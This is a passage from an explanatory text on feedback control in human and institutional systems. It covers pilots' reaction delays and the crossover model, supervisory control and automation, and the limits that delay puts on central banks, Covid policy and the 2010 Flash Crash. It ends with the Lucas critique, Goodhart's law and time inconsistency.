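A channel can have ample average capacity and still be useless for control. Suppose a deviation doubles each year, and the yearly report about it carries ten bits but is lost in half of all years. The average is then five bits a year, five times the theorem's minimum. But after *k* missing reports in a row the squared error is 4ᵏ times larger, and the chance of such a run is 1 in 2ᵏ, so longer runs add more and more to the average squared error, which grows without limit. For a deviation that doubles, Minero and colleagues' condition requires that fewer than a quarter of the reports are lost, however many bits each one carries. For the same reason, Sahai and Mitter show in *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* that Shannon's capacity is the wrong measure for a noisy channel inside a feedback loop. They replace it with *anytime capacity*,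 which also depends on how quickly the receiver can become sure of what the sender sent earlier. By that standard, a modest report that arrives regularly is more useful than a thorough one that a minister may suppress.

Information also has to change what the steerer does. Suppose a board decides on 100 proposals, and most commenters oppose 50 of them. If the board rejects 40 of the opposed proposals and 10 of the others, each decision carries 0.28 bits about what the commenters wanted. If it rejects half of each group, its decisions carry none, even if every commenter wrote ten pages. An analyst can calculate this measure from public records without estimating how many bits the comments contained.

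It can still count agreement as influence. The board may reject unpopular proposals because they are bad, and would have done so without reading the emails. In Los Angeles, some people at the agency thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the vote. But the consultant who ran the campaign also pointed to almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups that opposed the rules, and board members could have listened to them instead. To separate the effect of the emails from these other influences, someone would have to withhold the emails from the board on some proposals chosen at random, which a public body could hardly do with real comments.

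## Measure how fast a human operator can respond

People still need time to react after information reaches them, which limits how fast a change they can correct. Engineers have measured this limit, called control bandwidth, most carefully in gunners and pilots, who can miss the target or the runway if they respond half a second late.

### The crossover model

Before the Second World War, British aeronautical researchers thought it almost impossible to describe piloting mathematically, because pilots change how they fly when they change aircraft. Arnold Tustin, an electrical engineer at the company Metropolitan-Vickers, tried to describe gunners mathematically. In 1942 he lectured on the company's methods of designing gun controls, according to the University of Cambridge's *The Development of Control Engineering in Britain*. His gunners turned a handle to keep a powered gun on a moving target.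 Tustin found that how fast they turned it depended on what the error had been a moment earlier and how fast it had been changing then. The gunners' movements were jerky, so this linear rule was only approximate. Tustin called the part it did not explain the *remnant*.

*Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior* (McRuer and Krendel, 1974) describes tests that led to a more general rule. A professional instructor pilot held a stiff stick between thumb and forefinger and watched a screen that showed only the error, the gap between an unpredictable target and the thing the pilot was steering. The pilot tried to keep the error at zero. The experimenters then changed what the stick did.

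| What the stick sets | What the person responds to | Delay (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The running total of past error | 0.18 |
| Speed | The error | 0.14 |
| Speed, in a system that runs away by itself | The error | 0.07 |
| Speed, after a lag of about a third of a second | The error and its rate of change | 0.16 |
| Acceleration | The rate of change of the error | 0.43 |

The person behaves differently in each row, but the person and the machine together behave in much the same way. In nearly every case,

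speed of the output now = ωc × error T seconds ago

The pair acts like an integrator with a delay T, adding up the error over time. The *crossover frequency* ωc measures how strongly the pair reacts to the error. The output follows changes in the target that are much slower than ωc and barely responds to much faster ones. McRuer and Krendel call this the *crossover model*.

These figures come from one pilot, except those for the position test, which a relatively untrained non-pilot did. McRuer and Krendel estimated the delays by eye, sliding one trace along another until the two matched. They also report an enormous number of measurements by other researchers since 1957, and they regard the crossover model as the one rule that applies in almost every situation they consider. The model describes practised people who give the task their full attention. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare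 say that people behave most linearly when the target moves at random, so a linear model suits random targets best.

### The four-delays rule

The model implies a speed limit. Suppose the target stands still and the output is swinging back and forth across it. The error is then minus the output, so

speed now = −ωc × output T seconds ago

Try an output of cos(ωt), a steady swing. Its speed is −ω sin(ωt), and the right-hand side is −ωc cos(ωt − ωT). The two sides agree at every moment if ω = ωc and the delay is exactly a quarter of a cycle, ωT = π/2, because cos(x − π/2) = sin x. The swing therefore neither grows nor fades when

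ωc = π / (2T)

and each full swing lasts 2π/ω = 4T. Like the heater with old readings, the operator is always correcting an error that is out of date, here by a quarter of a cycle. With a larger ωc the swings grow, and with a smaller one they die away.

An operator therefore can't correct changes with a period shorter than about four delays. With a delay of 0.25 seconds, the shortest period an operator can correct is one second. For the pilot's delays in the table, it ranges from 0.28 seconds with the runaway system to 1.7 seconds when the stick sets acceleration. In the acceleration test, the traces show a nearly regular swing that was not in the target's movement.

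Operators have to stay well below the limit. The *phase margin* is the extra lag, measured as an angle, that a loop can take before it becomes unstable. In the crossover model it is 90 degrees minus ωc × T. With a delay T of 0.25 seconds and a crossover frequency ωc of 3 radians a second, ωc × T is 0.75 radians, or 43 degrees, which leaves a margin of 47 degrees. A further delay of 0.27 seconds would reduce the margin to zero.

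The same operator reduces slow swings in the target but makes fast ones worse, as these computed figures show.

| Period of the swing | Error left, compared with doing nothing |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 21% |
| 5 seconds | 44% |
| 2.5 seconds | 99% |
| 1.5 seconds | 192% |
| 1 second | 191% |

This operator reduces the error only for swings that last longer than about 2.5 seconds, ten times the operator's delay. For a swing of one second, letting go of the stick would halve the error. An operator who reacts more strongly can correct somewhat faster swings but has a smaller stability margin.

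McRuer and Krendel report that ωc rises with practice until it levels off. When the target moves slowly enough, the average squared error is about a third of (ωi/ωc)² times the target's average squared movement, where ωi is the highest frequency in that movement. If ωi is 1 radian a second and ωc is 3, the typical error is about 19 per cent of the target's typical movement, and doubling ωc would halve it.

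The rule applies only to changes the operator can't foresee. A driver who sees a bend ahead starts to turn before there is any error to correct, and a pianist doesn't wait to hear one note before moving to the next. The rule also holds for governments and other controllers with much longer delays.

### Pilot-induced oscillation

On 26 October 1977 the Space Shuttle *Enterprise*, a test craft that glided without engines, made its first landing on a concrete runway. Its commander, Fred Haise, was trying to touch down at a chosen spot. The nose began to pitch up and down, the craft hit the runway and bounced, and then it rocked from side to side. It steadied after Haise eased off the stick.

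Engineers call this a *pilot-induced oscillation*, a swing that continues because the pilot keeps trying to correct it. The crossover model offers a possible explanation. The Shuttle's computers took time to convert stick movements into control-surface movements, which lengthened T. A pilot aiming for an exact spot also tends to react more strongly to each error, which raises ωc. Either change reduces the phase margin, and both occurred when the Shuttle was closest to the ground.

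In 1978 NASA put an adjustable delay into the control computer of an F-8 jet, and one of its test pilots got into a similar oscillation near the runway. The Shuttle later had a filter that weakened the stick's effect when the pilot moved it rapidly back and forth, which lowered ωc when a worried pilot would be raising it.

Besides delay, a limit on how fast the control surfaces can move can also cause pilot-induced oscillation. In April 1992 a prototype YF-22 fighter pitched up and down a few metres above a runway in California, then hit the runway with its wheels up. The pilot survived. The control surfaces had reached their top speed, so the harder he worked the stick, the further they fell behind it. A 1997 committee of the US National Research Council, chaired by McRuer, preferred the term "aircraft–pilot coupling" because "pilot-induced" seems to blame the pilot for what is often a design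 fault.

### Supervising instead of steering

A person who is too slow to steer something can supervise a machine that steers it, as a householder does with a thermostat. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called this *supervisory control*. The supervisor plans the task, instructs the machine, watches it, steps in when something goes wrong, and learns from the result. The supervisor doesn't have to do any of this within four of the machine's delays, as long as nothing goes wrong faster than the supervisor can step in.

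In 1978 Sheridan and William Verplank listed ten levels of automation, from the person doing everything to the computer deciding and acting without regard to the person. At one of the middle levels, the computer acts only if the person approves, and at the next, it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a set time. These two levels look alike but differ a great deal under time pressure. If understanding a proposal takes two minutes and the veto expires after ten seconds, the supervisor has to veto proposals without understanding them or let everything through.

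In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who ends up with the tasks that were too hard to design for. Skills fade without use, yet the operator has to take over when conditions are abnormal and skill matters most. If a computer has the job because it decides better or faster than a person, the operator can't check its decisions as it makes them. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the most spending on operator training.

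Watching a machine that seldom fails is also hard. In experiments published in 1948, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer step around a blank dial for two hours and report its rare double steps. They missed noticeably more double steps after the first half hour. An alarm can monitor the machine instead, but then, as Bainbridge pointed out, someone has to notice when the alarm fails.

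The number of machines one person can supervise depends on how long each can be left alone. The computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a formula for robots:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

*Neglect time* is how long a machine can run acceptably without attention, and *interaction time* is how long the supervisor needs to get it ready to run alone again. If neglect time is 10 minutes and interaction time is 2 minutes, one supervisor can handle 10/2 + 1 = 6 machines, a number called the fan-out. The first machine needs attention again just as the supervisor finishes with the last of the other five.

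That schedule has no slack. If the two times vary at random around the same averages (following exponential distributions, the usual assumption for calls that arrive by chance), a machine that needs attention waits almost three minutes on average. Only about four of the six are then running by themselves at any moment, although the supervisor is idle for a fifth of the time. If a shared fault makes all six need attention at once, the last waits ten minutes. Mary Cummings and colleagues later added waiting times to the formula for this reason.

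Interaction time also has to include finding out what the machine has been doing. If that takes another minute, the fan-out falls from six to four. Better machines raise the fan-out, to 51 if each can be left for 100 minutes. But Bainbridge's problem then returns, because the supervisor sees each machine too seldom to stay familiar with it.

### Ten bits a second

The fan-out formula assumes that people attend to one thing at a time. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) reviews evidence that they do. When two tasks compete, people start the second only after a pause, and even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. The review's main claim is that almost all human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information a second.

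The measurement goes back to the early 1950s. As *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* recounts, Hick found in 1952 that the time people take to choose rises in proportion to the logarithm of the number of options, which implies a constant rate in bits. Zheng and Meister's leading example is a fast typist, who produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is 10 bits a second. The same method gives these rates for other tasks:

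- Memorising binary digits for five minutes: 4.9
- The computer game *StarCraft*, at competition level: 10
- Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded: 11.8
- Memorising the order of a pack of cards: 17.7
- Reading English: 28 to 45
- Recognising objects: 30 to 50

Zheng and Meister estimate that the senses take in about a billion bits a second, a hundred million times the rate at which people act. A tenfold difference between tasks hardly matters when explaining a gap that large, but it matters a great deal when deciding how many cases a person can handle in a day.

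One common objection is that people see far more than they can report. Zheng and Meister answer that vision is sharp only near the centre of gaze, and that people feel they see a detailed scene because they can look anywhere in it. Another objection is that much processing is unconscious. In reply, they point to an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. They calculate that even if a kitten's brain adapted perfectly to the stripes, it would have learned only about two bits.

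That reply concerns learning from what one sees, but the strongest objection concerns movement. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski argue that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which they believe carries most of the information a person handles. In Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study estimating the human brain's information* (2025), Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but noted that including processes such as walking could give much higher rates.

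Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains that the figure leaves out details of movement, such as pressing a key slightly harder, which doesn't change the text, or the fine coordination that turns one face of a Rubik's cube. It also leaves out the language, history and situation that a speaker and listener already share, which let a few words convey a lot. A minister can settle a great deal with very few bits by telling an experienced official "as last year". The 10 bits measure how fast people choose between options they already understand.

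This makes the figure a poor measure of judgement. A caseworker who is equally likely to grant or refuse a claim produces one bit per decision, so at 10 bits a second she could decide ten claims every second if she didn't have to read them first. A file of 2,000 words holds about 10,000 bits by the typist's measure and takes four to six minutes to read at Zheng and Meister's rates. This gives a rough minimum for her reading time, but it doesn't show whether she will notice that two dates in the file contradict each other.

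More bits don't mean better thinking either. A page of random letters holds nearly five times as many bits as an equally long page of a court's reasoning. Zheng and Meister point out that all their tasks have a criterion for a correct answer, which lets a researcher separate signal from noise. Judgements often have no such criterion when the decision is due. A good supervisor may also contribute most by thinking of an option that nobody had listed, which a count of choices between known options would leave out.

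## Compare institutional delay with the speed of events

A pilot can't correct swings shorter than about four times the pilot's own delay. By the same rule, a government whose responses take a year to have any effect can't correct cycles shorter than about four years. The operator in the computed example reduced only swings longer than ten times its delay. If the government reacted in the same proportion, it would reduce only cycles longer than ten years, and many booms and slumps are shorter than that.

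### Adding up the delay

An institution's delay is the time it takes to notice an event, decide on a response and act, plus the time until the action has its first effect. Suppose prices jump during a month. On average two weeks pass before the month ends, and statisticians need two more to publish the price index. The central bank's committee meets eight times a year, so its next meeting is about three weeks later. The bank changes its rate within a day, and the first effect on prices arrives, say, 26 weeks after that. The total delay is 33 weeks, so the bank can't correct swings in inflation shorter than four times that, which is 132 weeks or about two and a half years.

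The breakdown also shows where speed would help. Instant price statistics would save this bank four weeks out of 33. In an epidemic, most of the delay comes from noticing, so faster tests would save much more. When steps run side by side, only the longest adds to the delay, so a ministry that drafts its orders while it waits for the figures saves the drafting time.

### Phillips on lags

After building his water machine, Phillips studied how lags affect policy. In a 1954 article in the *Economic Journal*, he treated the government as a feedback controller. He found that a policy that looked right when judged by the economy's final equilibrium could cause fluctuations on the way there, or even make a stable economy unstable. In 1957 he used electronic simulators to study lags of different lengths and shapes. He found that the right policy depended heavily on these lags, and he thought economists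 knew far too little about real lags to give detailed advice.

The two-variable economy behaves the same way. With up-to-date figures, the rule of 1.4 × output gap + 2 × inflation brings inflation smoothly back to its target. The table shows what happens if the bank applies the same rule to figures two quarters old, starting with inflation one point above target.

| Quarter | Output gap | Inflation |
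|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | −2.4 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| 11 | 2.9 | 0.2 |
| 13 | −0.2 | 1.1 |

After three years of slump and boom, inflation is further from its target than when the bank began, and the swings roughly double in size with each cycle. If the bank had done nothing, inflation would have stayed one point above its target and there would have been no slump. If the bank responds half as strongly to the same outdated figures, the swings shrink by about a tenth each quarter.

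Economists disagree about how long the lags are. Tomas Havranek and Marek Rusnak, who combined 67 studies in 2013, found that prices take 29 months on average to reach their lowest point after a rise in interest rates. In 2023 Christopher Waller, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, argued that lags had become shorter, partly because markets now react to a central bank's announcements before it moves its rate. Estimates like the 29 months measure the time to the largest effect, whereas the four-delays rule counts only the time to the first. Multiplying 29 months by four would therefore overstate the limit, though an effect that builds up slowly also delays the bank somewhat.

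### When the deviation grows

A business cycle turns by itself eventually, but an epidemic or a bank run grows until something stops it. Suppose a deviation grows at a rate r, and the steerer applies a correction proportional to the latest reading, which is T old:

speed now = r × deviation now − k × deviation T ago

The correction strength k has to exceed r, or the growth wins. It also has to stay below a ceiling, above which the steerer overcorrects and the swings grow. At the ceiling a steady swing neither grows nor fades. Trying cos(ωt), as for the pilot, gives r = k cos(ωT) and ω = k sin(ωT), and dividing one by the other gives

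tan(ωT) / (ωT) = 1 / (rT)

The left-hand side is always greater than 1 for the swing in question, so a ceiling above r exists only if rT is less than 1. A deviation that grows at rate r doubles every 0.693/r, so the delay must be shorter than 1.44 doubling times. The range of usable k narrows well before the delay reaches that limit, as these computed figures show.

| Delay, in doubling times | Correction strengths that work, as multiples of r |
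|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 to 3.9 |
| 1 | 1 to 1.7 |
| 1.2 | 1 to 1.3 |
| 1.44 or more | none |

A steerer with a good model can get past this limit by calculating how far the deviation has grown since the reading, allowing for corrections already on their way, and responding to the result. But during the delay the deviation grows by a factor of 2^(delay / doubling time), so the response has to be that many times larger than the reading, and it magnifies any error in the reading by the same factor.

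This holds for other controllers too. Engineers describe a loop by its *closed-loop response*, which is how far the output moves when the target or the readings swing by one unit. The response depends on how fast the swing is, and its peak is the largest value at any speed. When something grows by itself, every linear controller that keeps it in check obeys

peak ≥ 2^(delay / doubling time)

The peak limits how wrong the steerer's model may be. If the peak is 10, a model error of a tenth can make the loop unstable if it is of the wrong kind and affects swings of the wrong speed. *How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?* (2021) gives a related bound, stated for linear controllers of linear systems. A nonlinear policy might do better, but a steerer should examine it before relying on it.

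Balancing a stick on a palm illustrates the bound. A short stick falls faster than a long one, so with a delay of a fifth of a second, the peak is at least 7.2 for a ten-centimetre stick, compared with at least 1.9 for a one-metre stick. Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, suggest checking the theory with an extendable pointer.

### Respect the unstable

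The control engineer Gunter Stein also used the stick in his 1989 lecture "Respect the Unstable", later published as an article (Stein 2003). In the article's introduction, the engineer Karl Åström recalls young colleagues telling him they had believed that only controllability and observability mattered. A stick of any length is controllable and observable, but nobody can balance a very short one.

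Stein built his argument on a result by Hendrik Bode about the ratio of the error with a controller to the error without one. In the pilot's table, this ratio was below 1 for slow swings and above 1 for some fast ones. Bode's result is that the logarithms of these ratios, added up over all speeds of swing, come to a fixed total that no controller can reduce. The total is zero for a system that settles by itself and π × r for one that grows at rate r. Stein compared the engineer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt but never get rid of it, and who has more to move when the system is unstable.

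His rule of thumb was that the fastest rate at which a control loop works reliably should be at least ten times the rate of growth. If we take the four-delays limit as that fastest rate, the delay can be at most 0.23 doubling times. The X-29, an experimental jet with forward-swept wings, had a ratio of only about seven. Several design teams worked on it, but none could give it the usual safety margins, and it flew under a special exemption.

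Stein's worst case was the Chernobyl nuclear reactor, which exploded in April 1986. At low power, steam in its tubes strengthened the reaction, which made more steam. The operating rules therefore forbade running the reactor for long below 700 megawatts, but no hardware enforced them. During an experiment the operators ran it at 200 megawatts, pulled out nearly all the control rods and disconnected automatic shutdown circuits. When the power began to rise, the remaining controls drove the rods in at full speed, which was too slow. Stein's estimate of the growth rate implies that the power was doubling in under half a second.

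### Covid as a control problem

If an epidemic doubles every 3 days and the response takes effect after 14, the delay is 4.7 doubling times. The peak is then at least 2^(14/3), or about 25, so model errors of about 4 per cent can make control unstable. Halving the delay to 7 days lowers the bound to 5 and raises the tolerable error to about 20 per cent. Slowing the epidemic until it doubles every 6 days has the same effect. In the spring of 2020 nobody knew the effect of a school closure or a lockdown anywhere near that accurately. One study of 11 European countries estimated that a lockdown cuts the *reproduction number*, the average number of people each infected person infects, by 50 per cent, with an uncertainty range of 10 to 80 per cent.

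*Can the COVID-19 epidemic be controlled on the basis of daily test reports?* (Casella, 2020) estimates the delay for four countries. People were generally tested only once they had serious symptoms, some days after becoming infectious, and laboratories could take a week or more to report. Casella allowed a further two to four days for governments to decide and act. He estimated the delay in noticing by fitting a model to the time between each lockdown and the peak in reported new cases. The table adds the lowest possible peak of the closed-loop response, computed from his figures without the time for decisions.

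| Country | Delay (days) | Doubling time at first (days) | Least peak | Doubling time after an early slowdown (days) | Least peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 12 | 2.5 | 28 | 4.3 | 6.9 |
| Italy | 9 | 2.6 | 11 | 5.2 | 3.3 |
| France | 12 | 2.8 | 20 | 5.3 | 4.8 |
| UK | 10 | 3.4 | 7.7 | 5.8 | 3.3 |

Even after the slowdown, every delay was longer than 1.44 doubling times. Casella tuned the model by hand and did no detailed error analysis, so the second digits mean little. But only a large error in the delays would bring any of them below 1.44 doubling times.

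Casella compared two strategies. Under *mitigation*, a government lets the epidemic run but keeps adjusting its measures so that hospitals can cope, which he says was British policy until 16 March 2020 and Swedish policy until at least June. This requires continual feedback control of a growing process. For the feedback loop to have what he considered a reasonable safety margin, the delay must be under 0.225 doubling times, almost exactly the limit that Stein's rule gives. With the delays of 2020, the reproduction number could then be no higher than about 1.1, and halving the delay would raise that limit only to 1.2.

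*Suppression* avoids the problem with measures strong enough to push the reproduction number below 1. The epidemic then shrinks, so the government does not have to calibrate its response precisely. Delay still does harm, because reported cases keep rising long after the lockdown starts. In Italy active cases peaked at 8 times their number at lockdown, and in France at 10 times. If 4 per cent of active cases need intensive care, a country with 5,000 beds can cope with 125,000 active cases, but if its cases rise after lockdown as much as Italy's did, it has to lock down at about 15,600. Casella thought politicians without training in modelling might easily overlook this rise.

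All four governments eventually locked down. In the UK, advice on 16 March to avoid pubs and theatres lengthened the epidemic's doubling time from 3.4 to 5.8 days, but the effect took about ten days to show in the figures. By then the government had already announced a lockdown, which brought the reproduction number to 0.97, just low enough for infections to fall.

Sweden is a difficult case for this analysis because deaths there fell from late April without a general lockdown, although many more people died per head than in Norway or Finland. One likely reason is that people who read about full hospitals stay at home without waiting for an order, which is feedback with a much shorter delay. Casella treats such changes as disturbances in his model and suggests they may explain why growth in France slowed well before the lockdown could have had any effect. He also concedes that no theorem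 proves that the limits he calculated for linear policies apply to every possible policy.

### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010 American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The timeline below tracks the E-Mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large companies. It comes from *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, which the staffs of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission published that September. Prices had been falling all day on worries about Greek debt, and the value of offers to buy E-Minis had dropped by more than half since the morning.

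| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund's program starts selling 75,000 E-Minis, worth $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-Mini falls by about 3 per cent |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | It falls by a further 1.7 per cent |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's computers halt E-Mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, the price steadies and then rises |
| about 2:51 | The fund's program finishes selling |
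| about 3:00 | Most individual shares are back near their earlier prices |

The fund had set its program to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of that size by the same fund, partly by hand, had taken more than five hours. The first buyers probably included *high-frequency traders*, firms whose computers trade very fast and hold little stock for long. They soon began selling too, largely to one another. In the 14 seconds before the halt they traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The program used volume as its measure of how much the market could absorb, so the trading that its own sales had set off made it sell faster.

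Duffy (2010), in *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy*, told the US Senate that the E-Mini fell by 12.75 points, or about 1.2 per cent, in roughly half a second just before trading halted. No person could have corrected this by hand, because a trader who needs two seconds to read a screen and send an order can't correct swings shorter than eight seconds. The exchange's computers halted trading automatically when a chain of triggered sell orders would have moved the price by more than 6 points. The exchange, whose parent company Duffy chaired, had set that rule beforehand, so nobody had to spend time deciding whether to halt. During the five-second halt, people could enter and cancel orders but not trade, and buyers came back. The price rose by more than 40 points in the three minutes after trading resumed.

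The wider market also had a rule for halting share trading, but Duffy explained that at that hour it required a 20 per cent fall in the Dow Jones index, which fell by just under 10 per cent. Individual shares went on falling for minutes after the E-Mini had begun to recover. Duffy believed that when the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in a share, orders moved to other exchanges. Many firms' systems had paused automatically so that staff could check what was happening. Some went back to trading by hand, but volume was up nearly tenfold and they could follow only some of their shares. Many trades went through at a penny a share or less, or at prices as high as $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades, and regulators introduced halts for individual shares.

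The causes remain in dispute. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found in *The Flash Crash* that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and traded much as they had on the three days before. This is compatible with the official account, since a program that is harmless on an ordinary day can make things worse when buyers are scarce. In 2016 Navinder Singh Sarao, a London trader, pleaded guilty to *spoofing*, or placing orders one intends to cancel. American prosecutors said his orders had contributed to the crash, but he does not appear in the 2010 findings. Duffy credited the halt with stopping the fall. He had an interest in saying so, and one crash is not enough to tell whether buyers would have returned without it.

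## Check whether people change their behaviour in response to steering

The people who stayed at home in 2020 before being ordered to were reacting to news of the epidemic, and people react to news of policy too. If they expect a lockdown on Monday, many will travel on Sunday and spread the disease that the lockdown was meant to contain. Heating a room doesn't raise this problem, because a room has no expectations. That people react to expected policy is the strongest objection to engineering models of society, and economists stated it most sharply in the 1970s.

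### The Lucas critique

The American economist Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that the coefficients of the large statistical models governments used could change when policy changed. Economists estimated the coefficients from past data and kept them fixed when simulating a new policy. In Lucas's account, the coefficients summarise decisions that households and firms made with some view of what policy would be, so if policy changes and people notice, they decide differently. In the notation of control theory, A and B depend on the rule that sets u.

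One of his examples concerns producers in many separate markets. Each sees the price of its own product at once but learns the general price level only later. If its own price rises, demand for the product may have grown, which is a reason to produce more, or all prices may have risen, which is not. Suppose surprises of both sorts are equally common and equally large. Producers then attribute half of any unexpected rise to their own market. If they raise output by 4 per cent for each 1 per cent they attribute to it, the economy follows

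output gap = 2 × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose inflation has varied at random around 2 per cent, and everyone expects 2 per cent. Output is 2 per cent above normal in years of 3 per cent inflation and 2 per cent below normal in years of 1 per cent. A statistician who fits a line to these figures gets the equation output gap = 2 × inflation − 4, which looks like a dependable trade-off. Planners who raise inflation permanently to 5 per cent therefore expect output to be 6 per cent above normal. They may get this for a year. Once people expect 5 per cent, output returns to normal, inflation is still 5 per cent, and the constant in the statistician's equation has changed from −4 to −10.

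The slope can change too. If policy becomes so erratic that general surprises have three times the variance of those in single markets, producers attribute only a quarter of a price rise to their own market, and the 2 in the equation falls to 1.

Economists had tested for a permanent trade-off between inflation and output by simulating long periods of higher inflation, and most major models showed one. Lucas showed that such a test would find a trade-off even in an economy without one. Suppose half of any deviation in inflation carries over to the next year, and people know this. The fitted equation could then have a coefficient of 2 on this year's inflation and −1 on last year's. These add up to 1, so the simulation predicts that three extra points of inflation will raise output by 3 per cent permanently, when the true gain is zero.

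Ignoring people's expectations can also make a policy's effect look too small. An *investment tax credit* refunds part of the price of new equipment, and one study of such credits relied on the assumption that firms would regard each one as permanent. But firms that expect a credit to end next year have a reason to buy now. For a credit that is off for five years on average and then on for one, Lucas calculated an effect about 4.5 times as large as the study's method implied. He assumed that firms adjust fully within a year, and said that slower adjustment would probably reduce the ratio.

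Lucas accepted that the models could forecast the next few quarters well, because people usually adapt slowly and forecasters refit their equations as new figures arrive. He considered long simulations worthless. He recommended that governments follow rules the public understands, writing that officials who want to predict how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence".

### Goodhart's law

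In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, made a similar point from experience. British officials had tried to control the growth of the money supply by using its past relationship with interest rates, and the relationship broke down. Under Goodhart's law, a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody uses it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its best-known form, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

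Suppose an hour of ordinary teaching raises a pupil's knowledge and test score by one point each, while an hour of practising old exam papers raises the score by two points and knowledge by 0.2. As long as nobody judges schools by their scores, teachers mostly teach, and scores track knowledge closely. When the ministry starts to pay by results, a teacher who moves ten hours from teaching to practice raises the score by 10 points and lowers knowledge by 8. The ministry can't predict this from earlier data, because hardly any pupils were practising then. Misreporting growth is a more extreme case, because officials change the reported figure without changing growth itself.

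Strathern's version is too strong, since how much a measure degrades depends on how easily people can change it without changing what it stands for. If an hour of practice raised knowledge by 0.9 points, the ministry would lose one point of knowledge for every ten points of score.

### Promises that a government will want to break

Kydland and Prescott (1977) took the argument further in *Rules Rather than Discretion*. They assumed that the government knows exactly how the economy works and shares its citizens' goals, and still concluded that "there is no way control theory can be made applicable to economic planning" if expectations are *rational*, meaning that people make the best forecast their information allows.

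The simplest example is a flood plain. The government would rather nobody built there, and says it will not pay for dams. But people know that once enough houses stand on the plain, the government's cheapest course will be to protect them. So they build, and the army engineers build the dams. Refusing protection is the best plan at the start, but it stops being best once the houses are there. Economists call such a plan *time-inconsistent*. Patents have the same problem, because once an invention exists, society gains by letting everyone copy it.

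For inflation, suppose producers behave as in Lucas's example, and a government wants zero inflation and output 6 per cent above normal. It minimises

inflation² + ¼ × (output gap − 6)²

If the government takes expectations as given, its best choice is inflation of 1.5 plus half the rate people expect. If they expect zero, it chooses 1.5, which lowers the loss from 9 to 4.5. People then expect 1.5, so it chooses 2.25, and both inflation and expectations rise until people expect 3 and get 3. Output is then normal and the loss is 18, twice what it would have been if the government had stayed at zero. Kydland and Prescott insisted that this can happen even when a government weighs all the future effects of its decision, because it can't bind its successors.

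Fischer (1988) explains that the case for fixed rules had a weak point before Kydland and Prescott, because a government free to choose could always choose to do what the rule required. Kydland and Prescott showed that people would not believe such a government's promise to do so. Stokey (2003), in *Rules vs. Discretion After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses that the problem needs little conflict, since it arises even when all households are identical.

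It is less clear that the theory explains actual inflation. The economist Alan Blinder observed that it appeared just before Paul Volcker's Federal Reserve and Margaret Thatcher's government pushed inflation down despite heavy job losses, which policymakers who gave in to the temptation to inflate would not have done.

### How macroeconomists gave up control theory

*How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy* (Chatelain and Ralf, 2020) describes what happened next. Economists had taken up control theory quickly in the 1950s and 1960s, and in May 1972 about 40 of them met 20 control engineers at Princeton to discuss further uses. After the two critiques, work on control methods for policy declined sharply in leading universities, though central banks continued some of it. Around 1980, engineers developed *robust control*, which looks for policies that work tolerably even if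 the model is somewhat wrong. Macroeconomists took more than fifteen years to adopt it, though they had adopted earlier tools within three. The economist John Taylor called the period a "dark age", and his 1993 feedback rule for setting interest rates from inflation and output helped to end it.

According to Chatelain and Ralf, the critics overstated sound arguments because they had already taken sides against active policy. They also used the tools they denied to governments. Kydland and Prescott's 1982 model of the business cycle uses Kalman's mathematics to work out how households behave, and assumes policy has no effect. Time inconsistency came from two electrical engineers, Marwan Simaan and Jose Cruz, who published it in 1973 in work partly funded by the US Air Force. When Kydland presented the idea to economists and engineers in 1975, an engineer in the audience saw no difficulty,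 since it only had to be treated as a game.

Kydland and Prescott also argued against planning by people who don't understand the economy. The planners estimate a model, choose a policy, find that behaviour has changed, and estimate again. In most of their simulations, this process settled on a policy that was consistent but not the best. In some, it never settled, and policy made the economy less stable.

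Chatelain and Ralf reply that these planners make a mistake that engineers know how to avoid. Suppose inflation doesn't fade by itself, each point on the interest rate lowers next year's inflation by half a point, and a central bank wants to halve any deviation from its inflation target within a year. It should raise its rate by one point for each point that inflation is above target. When it does, deviations halve and it concludes that they would have faded anyway. So it stops responding, finds that inflation persists, and starts responding again. A bank that included its own interest rate in its equation for inflation would avoid this mistake, provided the rate had sometimes moved for reasons other than inflation.

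That answers only one of the two worries. Chatelain and Ralf treat the Lucas critique as the problem of separating the economy's own behaviour from the bank's response in the data. But the producers in Lucas's model respond differently when inflation becomes erratic, and even careful analysis of data from calm years would not reveal this.

### When expectations help the steerer

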